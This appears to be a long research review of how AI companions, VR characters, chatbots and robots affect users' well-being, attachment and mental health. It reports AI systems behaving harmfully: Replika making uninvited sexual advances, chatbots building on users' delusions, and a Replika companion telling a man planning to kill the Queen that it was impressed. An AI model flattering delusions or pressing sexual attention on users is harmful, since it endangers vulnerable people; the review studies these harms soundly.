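These reports concern people harassing other people, but there is some evidence that characters controlled by software can affect users in a similar way. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, programmed characters harassed a woman. Some men experienced the scene in the woman's body, and others in the body of a man in the harassing group. In a virtual version of Milgram's experiment a week later, the men who had been in the woman's body gave about half as many shocks to a female victim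 as the others. The experiment measured the men's later behaviour rather than their distress, and the change was welcome, but it suggests that harassment by software can affect people for at least a week.

An AI character has most of the abilities needed to harass someone. It can follow a user around and stand too close, since people back away from virtual figures much as they do from strangers. The character can also make sexual remarks. In app store reviews, users of the companion app Replika have complained of uninvited sexual advances. Such behaviour can occur without anyone planning it. A creator might write a persona that flirts persistently, another player might goad the character, or the model might respond to a joke as if it were encouragement.

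The harm might be smaller when an AI character is responsible than when a person is, because users can tell themselves that nobody meant it. The Milgram experiments suggest that this reassurance helps only partly. But an AI character could be present every time the user returns, whereas a platform can ban a human harasser. Personal boundary settings, which keep other avatars at a distance, would protect users only if they also applied to AI characters.

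### Feelings of unreality after VR

Derealisation is the feeling that one's surroundings are unreal, and depersonalisation is the feeling of being detached from one's own thoughts, feelings or body. In both states, unlike in psychosis, people can still tell what is real. *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) reports the results of a randomised trial by researchers at the University of Bonn, prompted by gamers' descriptions of such feelings in online forums.

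The Bonn team randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the fantasy game *Skyrim* for half an hour, either in a headset or on a computer screen. Participants completed a depersonalisation questionnaire just before and after playing, then again a day and a week later. Immediately after play, symptoms had risen in both groups, and more in the headset group, but they stayed below the level that would concern a clinician. The effect was no longer evident a day later. Niclas Braun, one of the researchers, cautioned that the team had tested only one game and nobody with a psychiatric disorder.

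De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli (2026), in *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness*, compared three ways of playing the same 35 minutes of *Half-Life: Alyx*: on a screen, in a headset, and in a headset while walking on a treadmill that allows movement in any direction. Both headset groups scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the screen group, conventionally a large difference, on "positive depersonalization", a loosening of the usual sense of self that people do not find unpleasant. A similar difference in derealisation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

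This larger figure does not contradict the mild symptoms in the Bonn trial, because the questionnaires measured different experiences and a large difference between groups can still be a small change in absolute terms. De Pisapia and colleagues measured these states only once, right after play, so their study cannot show how long the states lasted. Twenty of the 68 people assigned to a headset dropped out, mostly because of motion sickness, compared with one of the 25 assigned to a screen. The remaining groups may therefore not have been comparable, and the results may leave out the people who reacted worst to VR.

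The effect of months of use is harder to establish. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023) surveyed 754 users for *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* and found no linear association between symptoms and time spent in VR over the previous six months. Symptoms were more common among younger women, newer users, people who had longer sessions and those who felt more strongly that the virtual body was theirs. The higher rate among newer users may mean that people get used to VR, or that those who feel unwell stop using it and so don't appear in a survey of users.

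Nobody fully understands what causes these symptoms. *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry*, a 2023 review, tentatively attributes them to the discontinuity between the digital world and the real one. Researchers can also produce them deliberately. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, 25 healthy people wore a headset that showed them a live camera view of themselves from outside, and they developed brief dissociative symptoms.

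None of these studies varied the characters, so they do not show whether an AI companion would make the feeling stronger. They suggest that the headset is the main source, so a figure on a phone or a desk should pose less of this risk, even if its user is just as attached to it.

### People with psychosis, dissociation or social anxiety

Broome and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric history, and the Bonn trial accepted only healthy volunteers, so neither study shows how more vulnerable people react. Marloth and colleagues try to fill this gap for clinicians who use VR with patients by listing the symptoms that might make someone vulnerable in VR. They say their list is speculation without empirical evidence.

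One concern involves the Proteus effect, in which a different virtual body changes how people behave, sometimes even after they leave VR. Some people with psychosis believe that an outside force controls their actions. If they noticed a change in their own behaviour after a session, they might take it as proof of that belief. The Proteus effect has been observed, but this reaction to it is only anticipated. The table separates observed effects from anticipated reactions for each group of symptoms.

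| Symptom | Harm that Marloth and colleagues anticipate | What studies have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Derealisation, depersonalisation | VR deepens an existing sense of detachment | Mild, brief symptoms in healthy people |
| Persecutory beliefs | Patients fear data theft, or that a virtual therapist is an impostor | Suspicion of neutral characters, especially those with still faces |
| Belief in outside control | Patients take a change in their behaviour as proof | The Proteus effect, but not this reaction to it |
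| Hallucinations | Additional false impressions overwhelm the patient | No direct evidence |
| Social anxiety | Exposure overwhelms patients, or virtual company replaces real company | More anxiety during VR exposure, but no direct evidence of withdrawal |

The review states that there is no empirical evidence of depersonalisation after VR, but the Bonn trial had provided some evidence four years earlier. The review is more persuasive where it combines known effects. For example, motion sickness can cause dizziness and nausea, and people with anxiety disorders may take these for the start of a panic attack and become more frightened.

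The small number of reported harms is only limited reassurance, because fewer than half of studies mention adverse effects, according to *Investigating the acceptability and validity of a novel VR paradigm* (2026). In the interviews reported in *Implementation of Therapeutic Virtual Reality Into Psychiatric Care*, nearly half of the clinicians and managers worried about effects such as panic or dissociation, while others saw no risks beyond those of their everyday work.

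Marloth and colleagues would let vulnerable patients use VR, with precautions. They recommend screening to find those who need closer support, talking with patients before and after each session, and telling them when software controls a character. If a patient seems to have confused the simulation with reality, the clinician should normally stop. These precautions depend on someone watching, and a person using an AI companion at home usually has no one to do that. Some companions also have a camera, a microphone and a long memory, so a user who fears surveillance would be partly right, which makes the fear harder to dispel.

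### Delusions, chatbots and AVATAR therapy

A character that can hold a conversation poses a further risk because it can agree with a user's delusion. Chatbots tend to accept a user's premise and build on it. If a user says that the neighbours are sending coded messages, a chatbot might help to decode them, where a friend would probably express doubt. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the Replika app, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that he had become psychotic. Chail had tried to get close to the royal family before he began using the app, so the chatbot seems to have encouraged his plan but not started it.

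Cases like this show that reinforcement can happen, but not how often. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. That would be several hundred thousand people, but the estimate doesn't show how many were already ill or how many became worse because of the chatbot's replies. These conversations were mostly in text or voice. A body might make a character's agreement more convincing, or a clumsy body might remind the user that the character is artificial.

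Psychiatrists have also used talking characters to treat psychosis. In AVATAR therapy, patients who hear a hostile voice work with a therapist to create an avatar whose face and voice match it. The therapist speaks as the avatar, at first repeating some of the insults the patient usually hears, then gradually giving way as the patient learns to answer back. In a trial of 150 patients that Craig and colleagues published in 2018, this reduced the severity of the voices more than supportive counselling did after 12 weeks, but the two groups no longer differed at 24 weeks. Other teams have tested related treatments in headsets. *Findings from RCTs on virtual reality based interventions* describes two large trials, one with 270 patients who heard voices and the other with 254 patients who had paranoia.

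AVATAR therapy depends on the patient responding to the character as if it were real, and the same response makes a hostile or flattering AI character risky. In therapy, though, the therapist chooses the avatar's words for the patient's benefit, watches the patient's reaction and can stop at any moment. The avatar becomes weaker as the treatment proceeds, and the treatment ends after a planned number of sessions, seven in the trial for people who heard voices. Researchers also screen patients. The trial of gameChange, a VR treatment for people with psychosis who are anxious about going outside, excluded anyone with active suicidal plans, according to *Virtual reality (VR) therapy for patients with psychosis*. People with such plans can use a commercial AI companion, which generates its own replies and has no planned last session.

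## How people become attached to media figures and AI companions

Research on lasting bonds with characters began with people who grew fond of radio and television performers. Unlike these performers, AI companions can answer, and many users come to regard them as friends or partners. It is less clear whether this attachment harms users. A year-long study of Character.AI users found a very small association between continued use and lower well-being, and a three-week randomised trial of Replika found no overall effect on loneliness.

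### Intimacy at a distance

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television hosts made viewers feel that they knew them. A host looked into the camera, chatted casually and paused as if for an answer. The programme came on at the same time every day or week, so the host became part of the household's routine. His manner hardly changed, which made him more dependable than many real friends. After a few years, a loyal viewer had shared memories with a host who did not know them. Horton and Wohl called this *parasocial interaction*. Later researchers used that term only for what happens during a programme, and called the lasting bond a parasocial relationship.

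Horton and Wohl's most extreme example, the American radio show *The Lonesome Gal*, closely resembles a modern companion app. Its host spoke tenderly to each listener as if he were her sweetheart, and thousands of men wrote to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl thought parasocial bonds were harmless for most people, who formed them alongside an ordinary social life, and worrying only when the bonds replaced that life. Researchers are still trying to establish how often this happens with AI companions.

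An AI companion can seem close for the same reasons television hosts did. It speaks to the user directly, is always there and usually keeps the same persona. Unlike a host who says "How are you?" to millions, it also responds to what the user has just said. If it has a memory, it retains some of their shared history, which with a host existed only in the viewer's head. It can also adapt, becoming more flirtatious or more earnest depending on what the user responds to. But if its persona drifts as a result, it becomes less dependable than a host whose act stays the same for years.

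De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists seven features of a figure that might strengthen a person's bond with it: it responds, seems to empathise, is available on demand, seems to have an inner life, validates feelings, does not judge, and makes people want to look after it. De Freitas judges that AI companions have all seven, at least in part, and that no other kind of figure, including pets and people, has the full set. This is a theoretical judgement about typical cases and does not measure how strong the bonds are.

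### Neuro-sama, a streamer that answers the crowd

Neuro-sama is a VTuber, a livestreamer that appears as an animated avatar. Most VTubers have a human performer behind the avatar, but a language model generates what Neuro-sama says. The character answers viewers as a private companion would, but has an audience of thousands, like a television host. For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12 and analysed the chat from eight streams.

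Neuro-sama's viewers posted about 550,000 messages in under 21 hours, more than seven a second, so hardly any can have received a reply. Even so, 99 per cent of the fans surveyed said they were fond of the character, and 98 per cent found the streams comforting. Most also recognised it as a piece of technology, with 72 per cent calling it a technical project by excellent developers. But 70 per cent accepted the description "virtual friend" and 69 per cent "electronic daughter", while only 45 per cent saw a program to test and explore.

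Some fans found Neuro-sama more authentic because the character is software. A human VTuber can slip and reveal the performer, but one interviewee said Neuro-sama's role-play "never breaks character". This fits Horton and Wohl's emphasis on a stable persona. It also suggests that telling people a character is artificial will not alone prevent attachment.

Fans can pay to have a message highlighted, which makes an answer more likely. About 85 per cent of the paid messages to the AI VTuber Neuro-sama were questions or instructions meant to steer the stream. On the channels of two human VTubers with similar shows, more than half of the paid messages were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. Neuro-sama's fans were apparently paying for a brief but real exchange, which television hosts could not offer their viewers.

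These figures come from devoted fans. Ye and colleagues recruited through fan groups and offered Neuro-sama toys as prizes, and over half of their respondents watched almost daily. The researchers warn of emotional dependency but did not measure it. A streamer's fans also have one another for company, which a private AI companion does not provide.

### How a bond with a companion forms

Attachment theory began with John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. The theory describes four signs of attachment. People seek closeness to an attachment figure, turn to it for comfort, feel distress when separated from it, and use it as a secure base, which means that its support gives them confidence to go out and do other things. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs.

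The bond usually starts with disclosure. According to social penetration theory, a long-standing account of friendship, people grow closer by gradually revealing more about themselves. Many users tell software things they would not tell a person, who might gossip or think less of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected chat histories from 237 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. Users sought emotional or social support in about 80 per cent of the sessions, and 68 per cent included romantic or intimate role-play. Role-play is not always disclosure, however, because someone speaking as a grieving knight may be revealing nothing personal.

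Whether the user keeps talking depends on the reply. A user who mentions a bad day at work and is asked about the manager has some reason to continue. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, feeling heard better explained why talking to a companion eased loneliness than the companion's conversational skill did. If the replies stay kind, the user begins to trust that the next one will be kind too, at any hour.

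Trust leads users to turn to a companion when they are distressed. In interviews with 14 Replika users, some described keeping the app open while they worked or talking to it every night before bed. Replika users in another study felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the assistant below all their human relationships, which suggests that fluent conversation alone does not produce this degree of closeness. When a companion changes or disappears, users show distress at the separation, and some describe grief.

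There is less evidence that companions act as a secure base. Some users say that a companion helped them socialise, but few studies compare this with the help people get from friends. A companion can also make users feel needed. De Freitas distinguishes wanting comfort from wanting to give it, and a companion that seems sad or vulnerable can make users want to comfort it. Similarly, when Neuro-sama's developer seemed to give a second AI character a less generous birthday stream, some viewers felt so sorry for that character that they became committed fans.

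Attachment to a chatbot can also fail to develop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reviews earlier research in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less and disclosed less as time went on, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. In a 12-week study of 28 recent Replika users, by contrast, relationships deepened gradually. Mitsuku was an older system that relied on hand-written rules, but the groups also differed in motive, since the Replika users had chosen their companion and the Mitsuku users were talking to it at the researchers' request.

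Attachment does not always lead to dependence. In a five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, researchers encouraged 89 people to talk daily with a general-purpose chatbot about their feelings. The participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Four weeks with a plain chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tried to observe a bond as it formed. They first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI to test whether beliefs about a companion's mind lead to a feeling of friendship, then deeper conversation, and finally attachment and signs of dependence. When they compared many factors at once, three were consistently important: the belief that the companion can think, plan and remember, the feeling of being with a friend, and active engagement in the conversation. General human-likeness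 had no consistent effect of its own.

The survey could not confirm the order of these steps, because participants answered every question at the same time. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle steps, about half of the significant links disappeared. This gives the proposed order some support but does not rule out others.

In the second part, 110 of the users talked to Study Bot, a text chatbot running on GPT-4.1, once a week for four weeks. It had no name or backstory of its own, only a short instruction to act as a companion and listen. It could draw on earlier sessions. After each session, participants rated it on the same questions they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how far Study Bot fell short of those companions, mostly on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

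| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70* | 0.58* | 0.28 |
| Feeling of being with a friend | 0.56* | 1.01* | 0.92* | 0.64* |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |
| Expected distress without it | 0.65* | 0.65* | 0.73* | 0.64* |

Study Bot did fairly well at first, fell behind in the second week and then recovered. By the fourth week, participants were not measurably less attached to it than to their own companions, though they still found the relationship less intense and expected to miss the bot less. Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop quickly, even with a generic chatbot.

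The result is weaker evidence about people who have never had an AI companion, because everyone in the study already had one. Participants' ratings of their existing companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot, and they may have already spent months forming a habit of relating to chatbots. Twenty-six of the 110 participants had also left by the fourth week, and if they were the ones who disliked Study Bot, their departure would have made it look more appealing.

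### Does long use lower well-being?

A 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues of 1,131 adults who used Character.AI found that heavier use was associated with higher well-being overall. But users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than the others, especially if they chatted intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. One survey cannot show whether the companionship or the lower well-being came first.

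In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. For well-being, they averaged ratings of life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. The second survey also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

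People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later and to have turned to them for companionship. Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being, but Zhang and colleagues found an indirect association, in which earlier use predicted continued use and continued use was associated with lower well-being. They suggested that this may be because time with a chatbot displaces time with people.

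The table gives their results as standardised coefficients. A value of −0.10 would mean that people one standard deviation higher in chatbot use were, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation lower on the other measure.

| Type of use | Earlier use and well-being, through continued use | Current use and in-person contact | Current use and well-being, through contact | Current use and well-being, by other routes |
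|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Disclosure | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These associations with well-being are very small. An indirect association of −0.03 is a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point well-being scale. But a small average could still hide serious harm to a few people, or harm to some and benefit to others.

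In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for only about 30 per cent of the association between chatbot use and well-being, which does not support their claim that it is the main explanation. The association through contact is about −0.02. The remaining −0.05 or −0.06 is larger, though not statistically significant.

The researchers also measured contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. Someone going through a divorce might see fewer friends, feel worse and start talking to a chatbot every evening. The study would record heavy use, little contact and low well-being, just as it would if the heavy use had caused the other two. When the researchers estimated what use might have been between the surveys, the association weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey, as one would expect if current circumstances account for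 much of it.

The study also lost 62.9 per cent of its participants before the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People who used the chatbots intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure. The dropout could have made the association look stronger or weaker than it is.

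### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Random assignment avoided the problem that people who choose a companion may differ from those who don't. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 of them finished. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which prevented them from searching the results afterwards for something that looked significant.

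The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure that includes satisfaction with friends and family), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But after one week, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale). A similar gap remained after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the study. Chatting may have reminded people of company they lacked, or the games may have taken players' minds off it.

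People in the Replika group who began with a stronger wish for company attributed more of a mind to the chatbot. Those who attributed more of a mind to it also reported larger, usually positive effects on their relationships, but their scores on the social health scale did not differ from anyone else's. They may have credited Replika with improvements that had not occurred, or the scale may have missed small changes.

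Replika was not especially habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of the 65 Replika users who replied said they had continued chatting, and six were still using it. Of the word-game players who replied, 62 per cent said they had continued playing.

The trial is good evidence that a few weeks of light use does not greatly harm or help the average adult. It could have missed small effects, because with fewer than 80 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The association in the year-long study was far smaller, so the two results are compatible. Participants also had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which discouraged the disclosure that attachment usually begins with.

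### Why lonely people may seek companions and fare worse

Lonely people have more reason than others to want an AI companion. They are also likely to have lower well-being a year later, whether or not they use one, because loneliness often persists. Companion users could therefore be unhappier than other people even if the companions had no effect or helped a little. Conversely, an app that attracts sociable, confident people would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

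A single survey cannot separate these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, a year apart, and compared those who started out equally happy, so their result does not merely reflect low well-being at the start. But a bereavement or a lost job between the two surveys could still explain it.

Random assignment deals with all such differences, known or unknown, provided that not too many people drop out. But it only shows what happens when researchers give a companion to people who might never have chosen one. Even within a trial, differences between people can affect the results when they decide for themselves how much to chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial of text and voice chatbots, found that people who talked longer were lonelier, but the researchers had not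 assigned them to talk longer.

The best way to test whether AI companions replace time with other people would be to take lonely people who want a companion, offer one to a random group of them, ask the rest to wait, and record how much time everyone spends with other people for a year. This would be expensive, and many of those waiting would probably download a companion anyway.

### What companions do for people

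The clearest benefit of AI companions is immediate relief from loneliness. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. According to De Freitas, who took part in that research, the relief recurred each day over a week of use but did not build up. Companions may therefore ease loneliness only temporarily, which would also explain why Guingrich and Graziano found no change after three weeks.

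Results also depend on whom the AI companion is compared with. In another experiment that De Freitas reviews, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely than people who texted an AI companion. The peers had met briefly beforehand, which may have given the human partners an advantage. Even so, a stranger is a lower standard than a good friend, whom few people would expect a companion to match.

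Some users report much larger benefits. In one survey, 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the app, but such accounts are a reason to be careful about abruptly taking companions away from people who rely on them.

In *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 612 long-term users in China. Those who were more attached to their companions were less lonely (β = −0.32), reported higher well-being (β = 0.41) and had a clearer sense of who they were (β = 0.51). All three were associated with more social activity offline. The survey would have missed anyone who tried a companion, felt worse and deleted it, so these figures probably make the apps look better than they are.

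Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which can reduce symptoms such as depression in the short term. They describe the evidence that companions lastingly reduce loneliness as still emerging. Therapeutic chatbots follow a structured programme, so their results do not carry over to a companion that chats about anything. The same caution applies to a trial of Replika with 120 severely lonely students, reported in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, because the Replika group followed a detailed plan that included psychological assessments.

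### Which adults respond most strongly

Loneliness predicts attachment less reliably than one might expect. In the word-game trial, lonelier people were no more likely to attribute a mind to Replika, but people who wanted company were (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness and wanting company often don't coincide, since someone who has been lonely for years may no longer want company or trust anyone who offers it. Guingrich and Graziano also compared the 31 most psychologically vulnerable Replika users with the other 47 and found no significant difference in how strongly they thought the chatbot had affected their relationships, though groups this small make the result only weakly reassuring.

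Insecure attachment may matter more than loneliness. People with an anxious attachment style worry that others will leave them and seek frequent reassurance, which an AI companion can give whenever they ask. Guingrich and Graziano cite research in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of how much people humanised objects. De Freitas adds that people tend to form bonds with objects when those close to them are unreliable. Both findings make it plausible that anxiously attached adults bond more readily with AI companions, but neither shows that they are harmed more.

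In the 2025 Character.AI survey, users with smaller social networks were also slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they disclosed more to chatbots. However, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship made up for the lower well-being associated with a small network.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) found a more favourable pattern in a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for company or emotional support. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, users with an average level of human connection scored 1.2 points lower than non-users with the same level of connection and similar circumstances. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few human ties and 0.7 among those with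 many.

This finding is compatible with the lower well-being of companionship users on Character.AI, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Guangzhou researchers compared users with people who did not use AI for company at all, while everyone in the American survey used Character.AI. Older people may also gain more from a companion if bereavement or poor mobility has isolated them. But the gap of 1.2 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few conversations a week. Part of it probably reflects existing differences between older people who take up AI and those who don't.

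Among the 168 users in Guangzhou, each additional point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had similar human networks. Dependence may deepen loneliness, or the loneliest users may rely on AI because they have nobody else to calm them down. The researchers recruited through community health centres and local activities, so they probably missed housebound people, who may have the most to gain from a companion and the fewest people to notice if they become dependent on it.

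## What a voice, a face or a body adds

People become attached to plain text chatbots, so a bond doesn't require a voice or a body. But either might strengthen the bond or make users more open or dependent. The largest experiment on voice found no reliable effect of this kind over four weeks. In a much smaller experiment, students confided more in a robot over time, while students using a chatbot confided less. The evidence on companions that appear in the user's own home comes from people who only imagined them.

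### Four weeks of typing or talking

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial that tested voice with ChatGPT and reported it in two papers, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Participants agreed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

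The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text only, a voice instructed to be more engaging than ChatGPT usually is, or a voice instructed to be more distant and professional. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

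The four outcomes were loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use. In the first reports, in March 2025, users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent, and had fewer signs of problematic use, than text users who spent the same length of time with the chatbot. This advantage shrank with heavy use. People who spent longer with the neutral voice socialised less and had more signs of problematic use than comparable text users.

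In a revised version that October, however, Fang and colleagues reported that neither the assigned mode nor the assigned type of conversation had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two results are answers to different questions. The March result compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but the mode affected how much time people spent. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of the voice's effect.

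It can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone talk two minutes longer, and that people with a strong need for company talk more than others and end the month lonelier, whichever mode they get.

| Need for company | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4 | 6 |
| Strong | 6 | 8 |

In a comparison of people with equal usage, such as those who talked for six minutes, the text users have a strong need for company and the voice users only a moderate one. The voice users will be less lonely, so voice will seem to have helped even though it had no effect.

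Another possibility is that voice is slightly better for people per minute, but the extra minutes do slight harm that cancels the benefit. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers assigned the mode but let people decide how long to talk. Minutes are also an awkward unit for comparing voice with text because, as Phang and colleagues point out, a person may type several questions at once but ask them one at a time aloud.

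The unadjusted comparison is the relevant one for predicting what happens when a company adds a voice to its chatbot, because longer conversations are part of the effect. It showed no significant differences. With about 330 people per mode, the trial could reliably detect differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large average effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Several features of the trial could have hidden an effect. Fewer than 40 per cent of the 2,539 recruits finished, so those who disliked their mode may have left. People in the voice groups could also type. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, too late to record any change during the first few days. Participants talked for about five minutes a day, whereas some companion users talk for hours, so the trial was a weak test of a voice's harm if that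 harm comes mainly from longer conversations.

The chatbot was also an ordinary assistant with an adjusted manner and no persona or backstory. Participants couldn't choose its voice, because the researchers randomly assigned either a male-sounding or a female-sounding one. The voice of a favourite character might matter more.

Across all participants, people were on average less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, and they socialised less. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change.

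### Emotional talk and the heaviest users

Averages could hide a stronger effect on a few people. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by total time, the heaviest users socialised less and had become more dependent by the end of the trial. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. An engaging voice may encourage some people to talk for longer, which would fit the higher average usage in that condition. But the heaviest users chose how long to talk, so their dependence could have caused the long conversations as easily as the reverse.

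However, one group of vulnerable users, those who scored high on dependence and problematic use at the first measurement, improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This comparison also adjusts for usage time, so it has the same weakness as the other March results.

Phang and colleagues also used a language model to look for emotional signs in conversations, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. In nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. This difference probably reflects who chooses voice and what they want to talk about, because when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the chatbot's messages showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice mode.

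In the trial, the engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users didn't consistently express more in return. This is some evidence against the idea that a warmer voice simply draws out warmer replies and the exchange escalates.

The researchers also followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of them rarely or never showed any given emotional sign. Roughly the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional talk stayed level or declined for most and rose steadily for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

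### Two weeks with a robot

A robot adds a body that shares the room with the user. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 14 university students do therapy exercises at home with a small robot and 12 do them with a chatbot. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts, and therapists often set such exercises between sessions. The study lasted 15 days, with daily sessions of about half an hour that were compulsory for the first eight days and optional after that.

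Both groups used the same kind of web application, and GPT-3.5 guided the exercises. The robot, called Blossom, had a grey crocheted cover and read the model's messages aloud in a synthetic voice. It moved its head from side to side while speaking, and slowly up and down, as if breathing, while waiting.

Four trained students then rated each of the participants' replies as high or low in *evaluative intimacy*, which means disclosing opinions, judgements and emotions ("I resent my brother for leaving"), and in *descriptive intimacy*, which means disclosing facts about oneself ("My brother lives abroad"). They also judged whether the person was actively engaged in the exercise. The table gives the average percentage of replies that were high in evaluative intimacy or actively engaged.

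| Share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High evaluative intimacy | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Active engagement | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

The robot and chatbot groups moved in opposite directions on both measures, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01 for intimacy and p = 0.03 for engagement). Descriptive intimacy did not differ significantly. The students apparently told the robot more about their feelings, but not many more facts.

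If the students had opened up only because the robot was new, their disclosures should have declined rather than risen as they got used to it. Two weeks may still be too short for the novelty to wear off.

Kian and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot's body, but the experiment doesn't isolate the body's effect. Only the robot spoke, so its voice could account for some or all of the result. The team also visited the students in the robot group to help set it up, which may have made those students feel more committed. The researchers do not say whether they assigned students to the two groups at random. With 12 or 14 people in a group, one or two unusually open or reticent students could shift the average considerably. The study also excluded anyone with a high score for depression.

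The experiment also did not measure attachment or dependence, and it did not follow the students for long enough to see whether they came to rely on the robot. Greater openness is usually desirable in therapy exercises, but with a commercial companion it would give a company more intimate information and could begin the kind of bond that grows out of disclosure.

### A face on a screen

Research on faces and bodies in software is much older than AI companions. In 2007, Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of studies comparing interfaces with and without a human-like figure. Adding a face accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in people's responses, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger on questionnaire answers than on behaviour, such as task performance. Adding a figure made more difference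 than animating it more realistically.

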